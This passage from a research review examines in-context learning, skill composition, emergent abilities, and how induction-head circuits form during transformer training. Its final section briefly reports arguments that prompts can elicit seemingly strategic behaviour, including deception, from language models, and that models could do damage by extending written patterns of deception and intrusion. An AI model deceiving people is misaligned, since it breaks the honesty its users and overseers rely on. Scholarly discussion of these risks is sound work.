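The threshold was about 120° for models with two, three or ten layers, and for tasks with as few as three weights. It rose to about 135° when the researchers added noise to the answers or changed the task to classification. For curved functions, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the weights. Models trained on only a few tasks spread over the sphere memorised them, so wide coverage wasn't enough by itself.

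Transformers did worse when the new function was of a different type from those in training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of functions. One mixture combined linear functions of all 20 inputs with linear functions of only two. The model trained on this mixture was nearly as good at each type as a model trained on that type alone, so it could identify the type from the prompt. A model trained only on the two-input functions did poorly on those that used all 20, even though both types are linear.

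A model trained on straight lines and waves could continue either one, but it struggled with weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, since the sum was then close to a plain line or wave, but erratic when both parts mattered. On waves alone, it handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. Only about 100 of its billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5.

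The two studies are compatible. Least squares solves every linear task, so a transformer that learns a similar method can also solve linear tasks it wasn't trained on. Continuing a line plus a wave requires estimating both parts at once, but each training prompt contained one or the other, so the transformer only had to choose between them. Goddard and colleagues also suggest that success depends on how the new tasks differ from the trained ones, and they cite experiments in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to the trained ones.

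### New combinations of familiar operations

The sum of a line and a wave is a simple case of combining two things that a model can already handle separately. In language, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested combinations with invented symbols. In one task, * means "replace each word with its opposite" and # means "swap the words":

| Input | Output | What it shows |
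|---|---|---|
| * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | Opposites |
| Sad Less # | Less Sad | Swap |
| * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless | Both |
| * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor | The query |

The models learned about opposites in training, but they have to learn from the prompt what each symbol means and that the two operations can be combined. The researchers tested 12 open models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks of this kind.

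More examples of the combined task helped, as expected, but more examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30, Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often as the number of examples of that operation increased. They seemed to match the query to examples that shared a symbol with it, instead of using both kinds of example together.

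To check this, the researchers replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the query with unrelated ones. Adding examples of the separate operations then had little effect. Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples didn't reliably help either, because a model could still apply an operation at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-operation example as a combined one with a step marked as missing. This suggests the main difficulty was working out how the operations fit together rather than performing them.

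Nine of the 12 models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But newer models also have trouble using what they have just learned. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompt contains a random walk that reveals how a set of items is arranged, and the model must use that arrangement in a few-shot task. Frontier reasoning models did better than open models when the items formed a line, but much worse when they formed a grid. Most could describe a grid reasonably well when asked directly, so they had learned at least some of the structure they failed to use.

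A familiar skill can also fail when the answer has to be in an unfamiliar format. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave models ten examples of finding the part of a sentence that a word like "not" applies to, then tested them on sentences with new combinations of words. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when asked to copy out that part, 69.8% when asked to put brackets around it, 32.6% when asked for only its last word, and never when asked to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. If the model had learned a general procedure for finding the negated words, its accuracy should depend much less on the answer format.

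### Coverage of the training data

A model is more likely to be able to do a new task from a prompt if its training data were varied enough, in the relevant respect, to favour a method that also works on that task. Whether the model met the exact task in training is a poor guide, because models can copy strings they have never seen and solve regression problems from a part of the sphere not covered in training, yet they can fail to combine two operations they know well.

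The best test of this idea in language models is to add variety to their training and see whether in-context learning reaches further. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on prompts with arbitrary labels, so the models had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. Instruction tuning had weakened the models' ability to follow flipped labels, which contradict the usual meanings. Symbol tuning restored that ability, even though the fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels.

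Training on varied tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can handle inputs from a new range. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers failed on such inputs, and suggest that the training inputs were too uniform. In their own test, training on more varied inputs helped models handle new ones, though the threshold was less clear than for task variety.

Like the Bayesian account, this explanation rules out little unless researchers specify in advance what the training data cover. Goddard and colleagues can do this by measuring the angle between two tasks before testing a model. No one has an equivalent measure for language, and Yadlowsky and colleagues note that it isn't clear what it would mean for a language task to be halfway between two others. Researchers can show that broader training extends what a model can learn from a prompt, but until they can measure coverage,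 they can't use the training data to predict exactly where a language model will fail.

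## Do abilities appear suddenly because circuits form suddenly?

Induction heads form abruptly as a single model trains. Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly, but in comparisons of finished models of different sizes, such as those in Wei and colleagues' survey of emergent abilities. The first finding therefore doesn't by itself explain the second.

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads start to form. Both small and large models have them by the end of ordinary training, so a graph of finished models by size would show no jump.

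A circuit that forms suddenly during training could still cause a jump in ability between small and large models if developers train the larger ones for longer. Suppose a circuit forms after about 100 billion tokens in a model of any size. If a developer trains a small model on 50 billion tokens and a large one on 300 billion, only the large one will have the circuit. Graphs of emergent abilities often plot ability against total training computation, which is roughly model size multiplied by training steps, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training. *The emergence of sparse attention* therefore leaves open whether emergence in large models comes from longer training, greater capacity or both.

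### Can the scoring create the jump?

There may not be a jump inside the model to explain. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Let p be the probability that a model gets one token right, and suppose that an answer has L tokens. If errors are independent:

P(whole answer right) = p^L

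expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size. For example, let it halve with every tenfold increase in size. Since p = exp(−loss), a ten-token answer gives:

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | Wrong tokens out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
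| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would score about 0% and 2%, and the ability would seem to appear at around 10 billion parameters. Yet the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model up. Even that model would get a whole answer right about once in 3,000 questions, but only a very large test would detect this.

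Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the GPT-3 family fitted the pattern. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. When they used more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

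They also found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. One was exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other gives a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on the second metric disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

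Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. In small transformers, accuracy at classifying handwritten characters rose gradually with model size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a model got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

This is strong evidence that a jump in accuracy doesn't have to come from a jump inside the model. It doesn't rule out internal jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. The jump in accuracy can still matter in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

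### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Berti and colleagues name several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, where performance is discontinuous even under continuous metrics. They also question the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench, which divides the range of scores by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

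*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested snapshots of language models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy improved only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The same was true of two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training, and presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation rather than an artefact of scoring. But these changes occurred within one training run, while Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing about models of different sizes.

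Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that an ability can seem to jump between model sizes even when the chance of learning it rises gradually. They trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that largely couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

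Suppose a training run's chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. With one run at each size, the most likely results are failure, failure, success and success, which looks like a threshold. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they would not see that the chance of success rises gradually.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the metric objection can't explain them. Capacity also limited success, but the threshold was lower than a single run at each size would suggest. Successful runs first appeared with three layers, or with two heads per layer, well before success became usual.

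Because repeating the full training of a language model would have cost too much, the researchers randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then trained the models further on news text with 10% MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each size. The runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score from guessing. The runs with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or above. The low-scoring group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this result concerns a fairly superficial skill.

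*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed emergent ability still appears when the metric, prompt or subset of the test changes, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. For in-context learning, researchers have identified at least part of the mechanism.

### Why a circuit with several parts forms abruptly

An induction head is of little use without a previous-token head, and vice versa. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* illustrates the effect on training with a toy model whose output is the product of three parts, a, b and c. If each part is a single number and the correct output is 1, then:

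loss = ½(1 − abc)²

rate of change of a = (1 − abc) × bc

The second line means that a learns slowly while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, it would grow at 0.9, or 90 times as fast. When the three learn together, training goes like this:

| Time | Each part | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
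| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The loss hardly changes during the first half of training, and three-quarters of its fall comes in the last 15%. But each part grows continuously throughout, so there is no sudden jump.

To see whether real circuits behave this way, the researchers used clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of a model's activations at the values a working circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest. They used a two-layer attention-only transformer and prompts that each showed two handwritten characters with random labels, followed by one of the two characters again. Without clamping, the model first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, stayed at 50% accuracy for a while, and then improved suddenly to nearly 100%.

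| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
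| The first layer's part and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The first layer's part and copying | Matching | Close to smoothly |

The abrupt change seems to come from three subcircuits that each develop smoothly when the others are already in place. One attends to the previous token and passes it on, another finds the match, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy, but here it could delay the formation of the whole circuit. Adding labels to the training data slowed copying but not matching, while adding characters slowed matching but not copying.

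These interventions are better evidence than watching the parts appear together, though they come from a very small model with one simple task.

### What ends the plateau?

The toy model leaves a puzzle. If every part starts at zero, none of them has any effect on the loss, so training has no reason to change any of them. Gibson and colleagues worked out what starts the process in their Markov-chain task, where transformers first count symbols and then switch abruptly to counting pairs. They simplified the transformer until two numbers dominated its training:

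- δ, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol
- β, how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer has recorded the current symbol.

Both are zero on the plateau. A rough calculation, which replaces sums with their averages, suggests that at first only the product βδ affects the loss. Neither number could then start growing by itself, and making both negative would work as well as making both positive. A more careful calculation finds two small extra terms:

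loss ≈ plateau loss − c_β β − c_δ δ

Each term comes from a weak correlation in the data.

The δ term exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it just left, such as "a" after "a b". Attending to the previous symbol therefore helps slightly, even without any matching.

The β term exists because, on the plateau, the first layer averages over all the symbols so far. If b often follows a, the average at each b contains slightly more a's than usual, because an a probably came just before. When the current symbol is a, attention to positions with extra a's in their average therefore weakly favours the b's, which are good predictions. One extra a makes up only about 1/i of the average at position i. Over a sequence of N symbols, these contributions add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly log N.

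Early in training, the two numbers therefore grow at these rates:

rate of β ≈ I log N / 3N

rate of δ ≈ F / 3N

I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains. The plateau slopes very slightly, and β and δ increase steadily while the loss barely changes. Once they are around 1, the softmax that turns match scores into attention weights rapidly sharpens the attention, and the loss falls steeply.

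β grows faster and sets the timing, so the formation time is proportional to N / log N. Going from 256 symbols to 512 should make it about 1.8 times as long. This is for models that predict only the last symbol. For models that predict every symbol, as language models do, the time grows roughly as 2N / (log N)².

Gibson and colleagues tested the account by replacing the second-to-last symbol with a random one, which removes the first correlation. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ now grew with the square of training time, because it could increase only through its link with β. The N / log N rule also held in a two-layer transformer closer to the standard design. The theory doesn't account for the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position.

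*The emergence of sparse attention* describes a similar process in a task where only one token in the sequence matters. Attention starts out evenly spread, so in a sequence of 512 tokens the relevant one gets 1/512 of it. The weights that turn this token into an answer learn slowly from such a faint signal. Until they are partly right, attending to the token brings little benefit. After that, better weights and better attention reinforce each other, and the loss drops. In the simplified model, the length of the plateau is approximately:

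plateau ∝ T √d / B

T is the sequence length, d is the dimension of each token's vector, and B is the number of times the relevant token appears. If the token appears four times instead of once, the plateau is about a quarter as long.

In the recall task, where the model looks up an item's partner in a list, repetition within the context made learning up to about four times as fast. Making a few items more common across the training data roughly doubled the speed. But with too much repetition, models learned to give the most frequent answer in the list, which often works when the query appears several times but fails on lists without repeats.

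### A threshold in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a different kind of sudden change, which occurs across models trained on different amounts of data. They analysed a single attention layer that has to output the previous token, which is the first step of the induction circuit. Their Bayesian theory applies to training rather than to prompts. It calculates the most probable attention pattern given the training data and a prior over the weights.

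The most probable attention pattern is to attend evenly to everything when there is little data, and to the previous token when there is enough. In standard softmax attention, these are two separate optima, so the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other, at about 300 training sequences in the main experiment. In linear attention, the pattern shifts gradually. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched both predictions.

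Lavie and colleagues conclude that there is no warning before the threshold with softmax attention, while Gibson and colleagues find that β and δ grow throughout the plateau. These can both be true, because a model trained to completion on slightly too little data can lack any trace of copying, while a model partway through a plateau already has some. Lavie and colleagues' theory also predicts where the threshold lies from the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the training settings. Someone with the right theory could therefore expect a jump that they would miss by extrapolating from the loss.

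### Copying and translation in Pythia models

Niu and colleagues looked for sudden changes across the public training snapshots of the Pythia language models. The models were almost unable to copy a random sequence at step 512 but could partly do it at step 1,000. The log probability of the correct token, the measure Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, jumped in the same interval. This fits the law found by Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts that induction heads start to form at around step 390 in these models. However, there are no snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000, and the models trained on about a billion tokens in that time, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks.

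Abilities on harder tasks developed differently. Translating single words from examples improved gradually over most of training and predictably with model size. A third task required models to suppose that two countries had switched capitals and name the new capital of one of them. Accuracy on this task rose and fell throughout training.

Gradual improvement can come from many sudden changes. If a model learned each of 200 word pairs suddenly but at a different time, its average accuracy would still rise smoothly. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

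In Pythia 12B, the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores was split into 5,120 directions, and each direction was measured by how much it favoured the correct answer. On every task tested, the best single direction was strongest at around training step 1,000. The number of directions above a fixed strength peaked later, at around step 20,000, then declined and levelled off.

Niu and colleagues suggest that this regular pattern could be a reference for abilities that sometimes appear abruptly, and argue that it counts against the fear of harmful abilities emerging without warning. There is little evidence for this. The pattern is much the same for copying, translation and switched capitals, so researchers can't use it to tell which of them a model is about to learn.

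### Can anyone forecast an ability before it appears?

Researchers can often predict quite accurately when a known circuit will form in a familiar kind of model. Aoyama and colleagues can use two training settings to predict when induction heads will form. Clamping might let researchers estimate how new data would affect a circuit's timing without a full training run, since each subcircuit learns much faster alone.

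But these methods depend on having already seen the finished circuit. *The emergence of sparse attention* points out that researchers can usually define measures of hidden progress only after the ability has emerged. The paper's formulas also changed with the model. The plateau grew with the vector length to the power of 0.49 in the simplified model and 1.29 in a standard transformer, so using the first exponent to forecast the second model would badly underestimate the effect of longer vectors.

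Knowing when one circuit will form may also be of little help in predicting when the abilities people care about will appear. The HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks at about the usual time even though they were poor at copying.

Forecasts based on behaviour don't require a known circuit. Someone with only the three smallest models in the ten-token example could see the loss halving at each size, extend the trend, and correctly predict 37% accuracy at 100 billion parameters. This works if the per-token loss keeps falling smoothly and if someone has thought to test for the ability. *The emergence of sparse attention* cites Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning small models on a task can help predict whether larger models can do it without fine-tuning.

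If Zhao and colleagues are right, some forecasts can only be probabilities, because two runs of the same size on the same data may end up with different abilities. Musat and colleagues found something similar in simplified transformers that could solve a task with more than one circuit. The random starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Estimating such probabilities directly takes many training runs, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest ones.

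## Are emergent abilities only in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that in-context learning explains most of the abilities others had reported as emergent. In their view, larger models are better at in-context learning, and a new ability seems to appear when a model becomes good enough at it to pass a particular test.

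Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, restate the argument and build on it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Base models can do the benchmark tasks only when the prompt includes examples.
2. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, lets an instruction play the part of the examples. A tuned model that answers without examples is therefore still using in-context learning.
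3. In-context learning depends on the training data.
4. So making a model larger doesn't by itself give it an independent ability to reason, or a hazardous ability that nobody could have foreseen.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath co-wrote both papers and two others that supply much of the evidence, so the case comes largely from one circle of researchers.

### Do base models need examples?

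Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing on 20 of them when the prompt had no examples. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar rather than reasoning.

Bonial and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about five books on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the grey one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the grey, and the purple is second from the right. The order must therefore be black, blue, grey, purple, red. They say that base models can solve such puzzles only when the prompt includes solved examples.

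The examples help much more on some tasks than on others. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) found that the examples raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 18.9% to 28.7% on logical deduction, where guessing gives 20%, and from 0.7% to 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

A few solved problems are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so most of what it needed must already have been in its weights. The examples showed it what to do with the question. The premise therefore seems mostly right for these models, but it shows only that the tests require in-context learning, not that in-context learning fully explains the results. A larger model might pass because it makes better use of the examples or because it has learned a better way to solve maths problems, and the scores alone can't tell us which.

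### Can an instruction play the part of examples?

In about 1,000 experiments, Lu and colleagues found that tuned models without examples solved many of the same tasks as base models with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied the relationship more closely. They instruction-tuned 90 models, all made from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B. For the standard version, they used 20,000 prompts from 37 tasks. They then compared tuned and base models on 21 tasks. These are some of the results for Llama 2 13B, averaged over three tuning runs:

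| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right ending for a story | 50% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| Answer questions about social situations | 33% | 36.9% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Logical deduction | 20% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| Track seven shuffled objects | 14% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 50% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 61.7% |
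| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 33% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 80.7% |

Six of the 21 tasks, including logical deduction and object tracking, were unlike anything in the tuning data. On all six, the tuned model scored below the base model given examples, by about 7 points at most. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models can't solve any task that base models can't solve from examples.

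QNLI is an exception in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' results. The large gap on SNLI is easy to explain because SNLI was in the tuning data, but QNLI was not. Even when the researchers left all natural-language inference tasks, the category that includes both, out of the tuning data, the tuned model scored 66.3% on QNLI, compared with 51.5% for the base model with QNLI examples in its prompt. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed gaps in the same direction, of about 7 and 10 points. Tuning on other tasks, such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, may have taught the models something useful for QNLI. If so, tuning does more than make examples unnecessary, though the researchers do allow for the influence of the tuning data.

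Their main evidence is a statistically significant rank correlation between the scores of tuned and base models, which means the two tend to score relatively high or low on the same tasks. In one set of inference experiments, the correlation was 0.71 between tuned models and base models given machine-written examples. Calculated from the published scores for all 21 tasks, the correlation between the tuned Llama 2 13B and its base model with examples is about 0.68.

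But the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.65 between the tuned Llama 2 13B and the base version of Mistral 7B, which a different company trained. On only the 14 tasks with a fixed set of options, after subtracting the score expected from guessing, the tuned Llama correlates more strongly with Mistral (0.78) than with its own base model (0.70). The correlation therefore seems to reflect which tasks are hard for models of this kind in general, and it provides little evidence about what tuning did to Llama.

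Even if the two models solved exactly the same tasks, that wouldn't show that they use the same mechanism. Recurrent networks, for example, can learn in context without attention heads. A better test would be to find the heads a base model relies on to do a task from examples, then check whether disabling the same heads in the tuned model stops it from following an instruction to do that task.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues came closer to testing the mechanism with a model called SampleGen. They trained it to respond to an instruction by writing two examples of the task and then its answer. They then gave those examples to the base model. On the questions about social situations, these examples raised the base model's accuracy from 36.9% to 54.1%, while real examples raised it to 63.7%.

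So a tuned model can turn an instruction into usable examples, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary tuned model does something similar internally. The researchers also point out that SampleGen's answers might not depend on the examples it wrote. On the inference tasks, the correlation between its scores and those of the base model that used its examples was only 0.36 and not statistically significant.

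### What happens when a model loses in-context learning?

If emergent abilities depend on in-context learning, damaging in-context learning should prevent them from appearing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) reports a case that fits this prediction, found while studying how to teach a model a new language.

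They took Llama 2 7B, which had seen very little Basque, and trained one version further on only Basque text and another on a mixture that was 20% English. To measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque, they used prompts without words, such as "85, 24, 63: 85; 29, 47, 79: 79; 19, 81, 88:". The rule is to pick the largest number, so the answer is 88.

| | Before | Basque and English | Basque only |
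|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Basque text (lower is better) | 23.6 | 3.35 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy on wordless prompts | 44.7% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Accuracy on Basque multiple-choice tests | 27.4% | 34.1% | 28.9% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two versions had become almost equally good at predicting Basque. But the Basque-only version lost nearly all of its in-context learning in the first few steps, and later recovered less than half of it. The other version's accuracy on the Basque tests jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version's never did. Elhady and colleagues call the ability emergent because it appeared suddenly during training, not because larger models had it. The result is evidence against the idea that an ability appears once the pre-training loss falls far enough.

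They hypothesise that the early loss of in-context learning prevented the later improvement. Another result supports this: including English in only the first 10% of training was enough to preserve in-context learning (42.9%) and raise accuracy on the Basque tests (35.1%). Using a running average of the weights, which keeps them from changing too much, also reduced the need for English.

However, training on Basque alone may also have damaged other abilities, because after 100 steps the Basque-only version's weights had moved seven times as far from their starting values as the other version's. Basque scores can also improve while in-context learning gets worse. When Llama 2 13B trained on Basque alone, its accuracy on wordless prompts fell from 49.2% to 29.4%, but its accuracy on the Basque tests rose from 29.5% to 35.2%. In-context learning wasn't enough by itself either, since a training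 method that barely changed Llama 2 7B's weights preserved in-context learning well but hardly improved the Basque scores.

This experiment supports only part of the argument, because all the Basque tests include examples in the prompt, usually five. A model that can't use examples will do badly on such tests whatever else it can do. The experiment is good evidence that few-shot performance needs in-context learning, but it doesn't show that a tuned model needs it for tasks it does without examples.

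### What does dependence on training data rule out?

Everything a model learns, including any general ability to reason, depends on its training data. We cannot infer a limit on the model's abilities from this dependence without specifying which tasks the data enable it to perform, and nobody can yet do that for web text.

Bonial and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse as tasks move away from their training data. For example, models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones. They also cite Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, though still better than chance. These results show that familiarity helps, but they don't identify a point beyond which a model can't go.

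The dependence also varies with the task. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the Pythia models' output probabilities with how often related phrases occurred together in the training data. The correlation grew with model size on trivia questions, exceeding 0.35 in the largest model, but shrank on translation and school maths. Larger models seem to rely more on stored associations when the answer is in the data and less when it isn't.

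Training data can also teach a general procedure that works on material the data never included. For instance, some of Zhao and colleagues' small transformers could add longer numbers than any they had trained on. This ability came entirely from the training data, but a list of the sums in that data would have been a poor guide to what the models could do.

There is some evidence of general procedures in language models too. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who gave models short sequences that followed an abstract rule, such as ABA ("dog, car, dog") or ABB ("dog, car, car"). Three groups of attention heads handled the task:

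1. Heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, A or B.
2. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in later layers turn that role back into a word.

A simple decoder could read the roles from the first group with over 98% accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on. The circuit appeared in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust version of the first group and did poorly on the task.

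This circuit performs a form of in-context learning, and the models presumably learned it from text. But it works on roles rather than particular words, so it may be limited by how complicated a pattern the model can represent rather than by which patterns the model has seen.

The middle heads also correlated strongly with function-vector heads (0.86) but hardly at all with ordinary induction heads (0.11). "In-context learning" therefore covers several mechanisms, and larger models may have some that smaller ones lack. Even if every emergent ability were in-context learning, some forms of in-context learning could themselves be emergent.

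### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial and colleagues call their version of the argument context-directed extrapolation. They propose that a model extrapolates from patterns it learned in training, which they call priors, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses. Examples in the prompt do this for a base model, and an instruction can do it for a tuned model.

They offer this as an alternative to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only produce likely next words, and to the view that they have advanced reasoning like a human's. They cite an experiment against the parrot view that used an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity. After seeing one definition, models could interpret new uses of the phrase, which could not have been in their training data.

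Bonial and colleagues argue against the advanced-reasoning view by placing language models at "understanding" on a scale from education research that runs from remembering to understanding to applying, and beyond. A student at the understanding level can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar verbs. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language is applying that knowledge.

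Some of their evidence for this is old. They cite Shapira and colleagues (2023), who tested whether models could spot a faux pas in a short story. The best models, which were versions of Flan-T5, scored 0.4, about half the average for children aged 9 to 11. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Bonial and colleagues also argue that in-context learning can't amount to advanced reasoning because the person who chooses the examples has already found the general rule. This is reasonable for base models, but on their own account, tuned models don't need examples. A user can therefore pose a problem without knowing how to solve it, and SampleGen generated its own examples.

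They make two predictions:

- Changes to a prompt that preserve the task's meaning should affect the results more than changes that preserve its surface form but disrupt the cue that selects a prior.
- When the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous, results on tests of application should vary widely, even if the model does well on tests of remembering and understanding.

The first prediction is puzzling as worded. If the cue determines which prior the model uses, disrupting the cue should have the larger effect. The second is clearer, but many accounts would predict unstable performance on unfamiliar problems. Bonial and colleagues support both with published results rather than new experiments designed to test them.

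Bonial and colleagues also say their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply its knowledge when adversarial changes to the prompt "explicitly rule out training priors". It is hard to know when a prompt has done this. The phrase "winking at pringles" was new, but the models had seen countless definitions and idioms, so Bonial and colleagues can count the success as extrapolation. They could say the same of almost any success, because they define extrapolation as estimating values outside the range of the known data, without limiting how far outside. As with the Bayesian account, researchers would have to specify the priors and how far they extend before running the test.

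Their advice on designing tests is more useful. They suggest making small edits that reverse the correct answer, such as swapping two people's roles, and checking whether a model can use a new definition in a situation with a different structure. Consistent success on such tests would at least make it unlikely that the model is relying on familiar wording.

### Can a prompt make a model dangerous?

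Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning partly because of safety concerns. They warned that testing a model once doesn't establish what it can do, because a prompt can still change its behaviour after training. They also warned that in-context learning could produce surprising and unwanted behaviour in situations unlike those the model was trained on.

Niu and colleagues reply that this ability has limits that can be traced to pre-training, since even simple copying gets worse with rarer tokens. They conjecture that a model's general ability has an upper bound that no amount of in-context learning can overcome.

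In-context learning must have some bound, because a model with fixed weights can do only so much computation on a prompt of a given length. This counts against the fear that a model could learn to do anything from a prompt. But the copying results don't show where the bound is. The limit that Niu and colleagues found concerns unfamiliar tokens, which a dangerous request needn't contain, and they accept that in-context learning extends to unfamiliar tasks.

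Olsson and colleagues' warning could hold even if in-context learning is limited, because a prompt only has to bring out behaviour that the testers didn't see. Flipped labels, for example, were enough to make text-davinci-002 get most answers wrong. Tracing a behaviour to the training data afterwards is also different from predicting it.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further than Niu and colleagues and suggest that concerns about an existential threat are overstated, because models extend existing patterns instead of making "truly novel inference steps". Bonial and colleagues similarly argue that a prompt can elicit seemingly strategic behaviour, such as deception, from a model that has no intentions of its own. Both points may be correct, but a model could still do damage by extending familiar patterns, because people have written a great deal about deception and breaking into computers.

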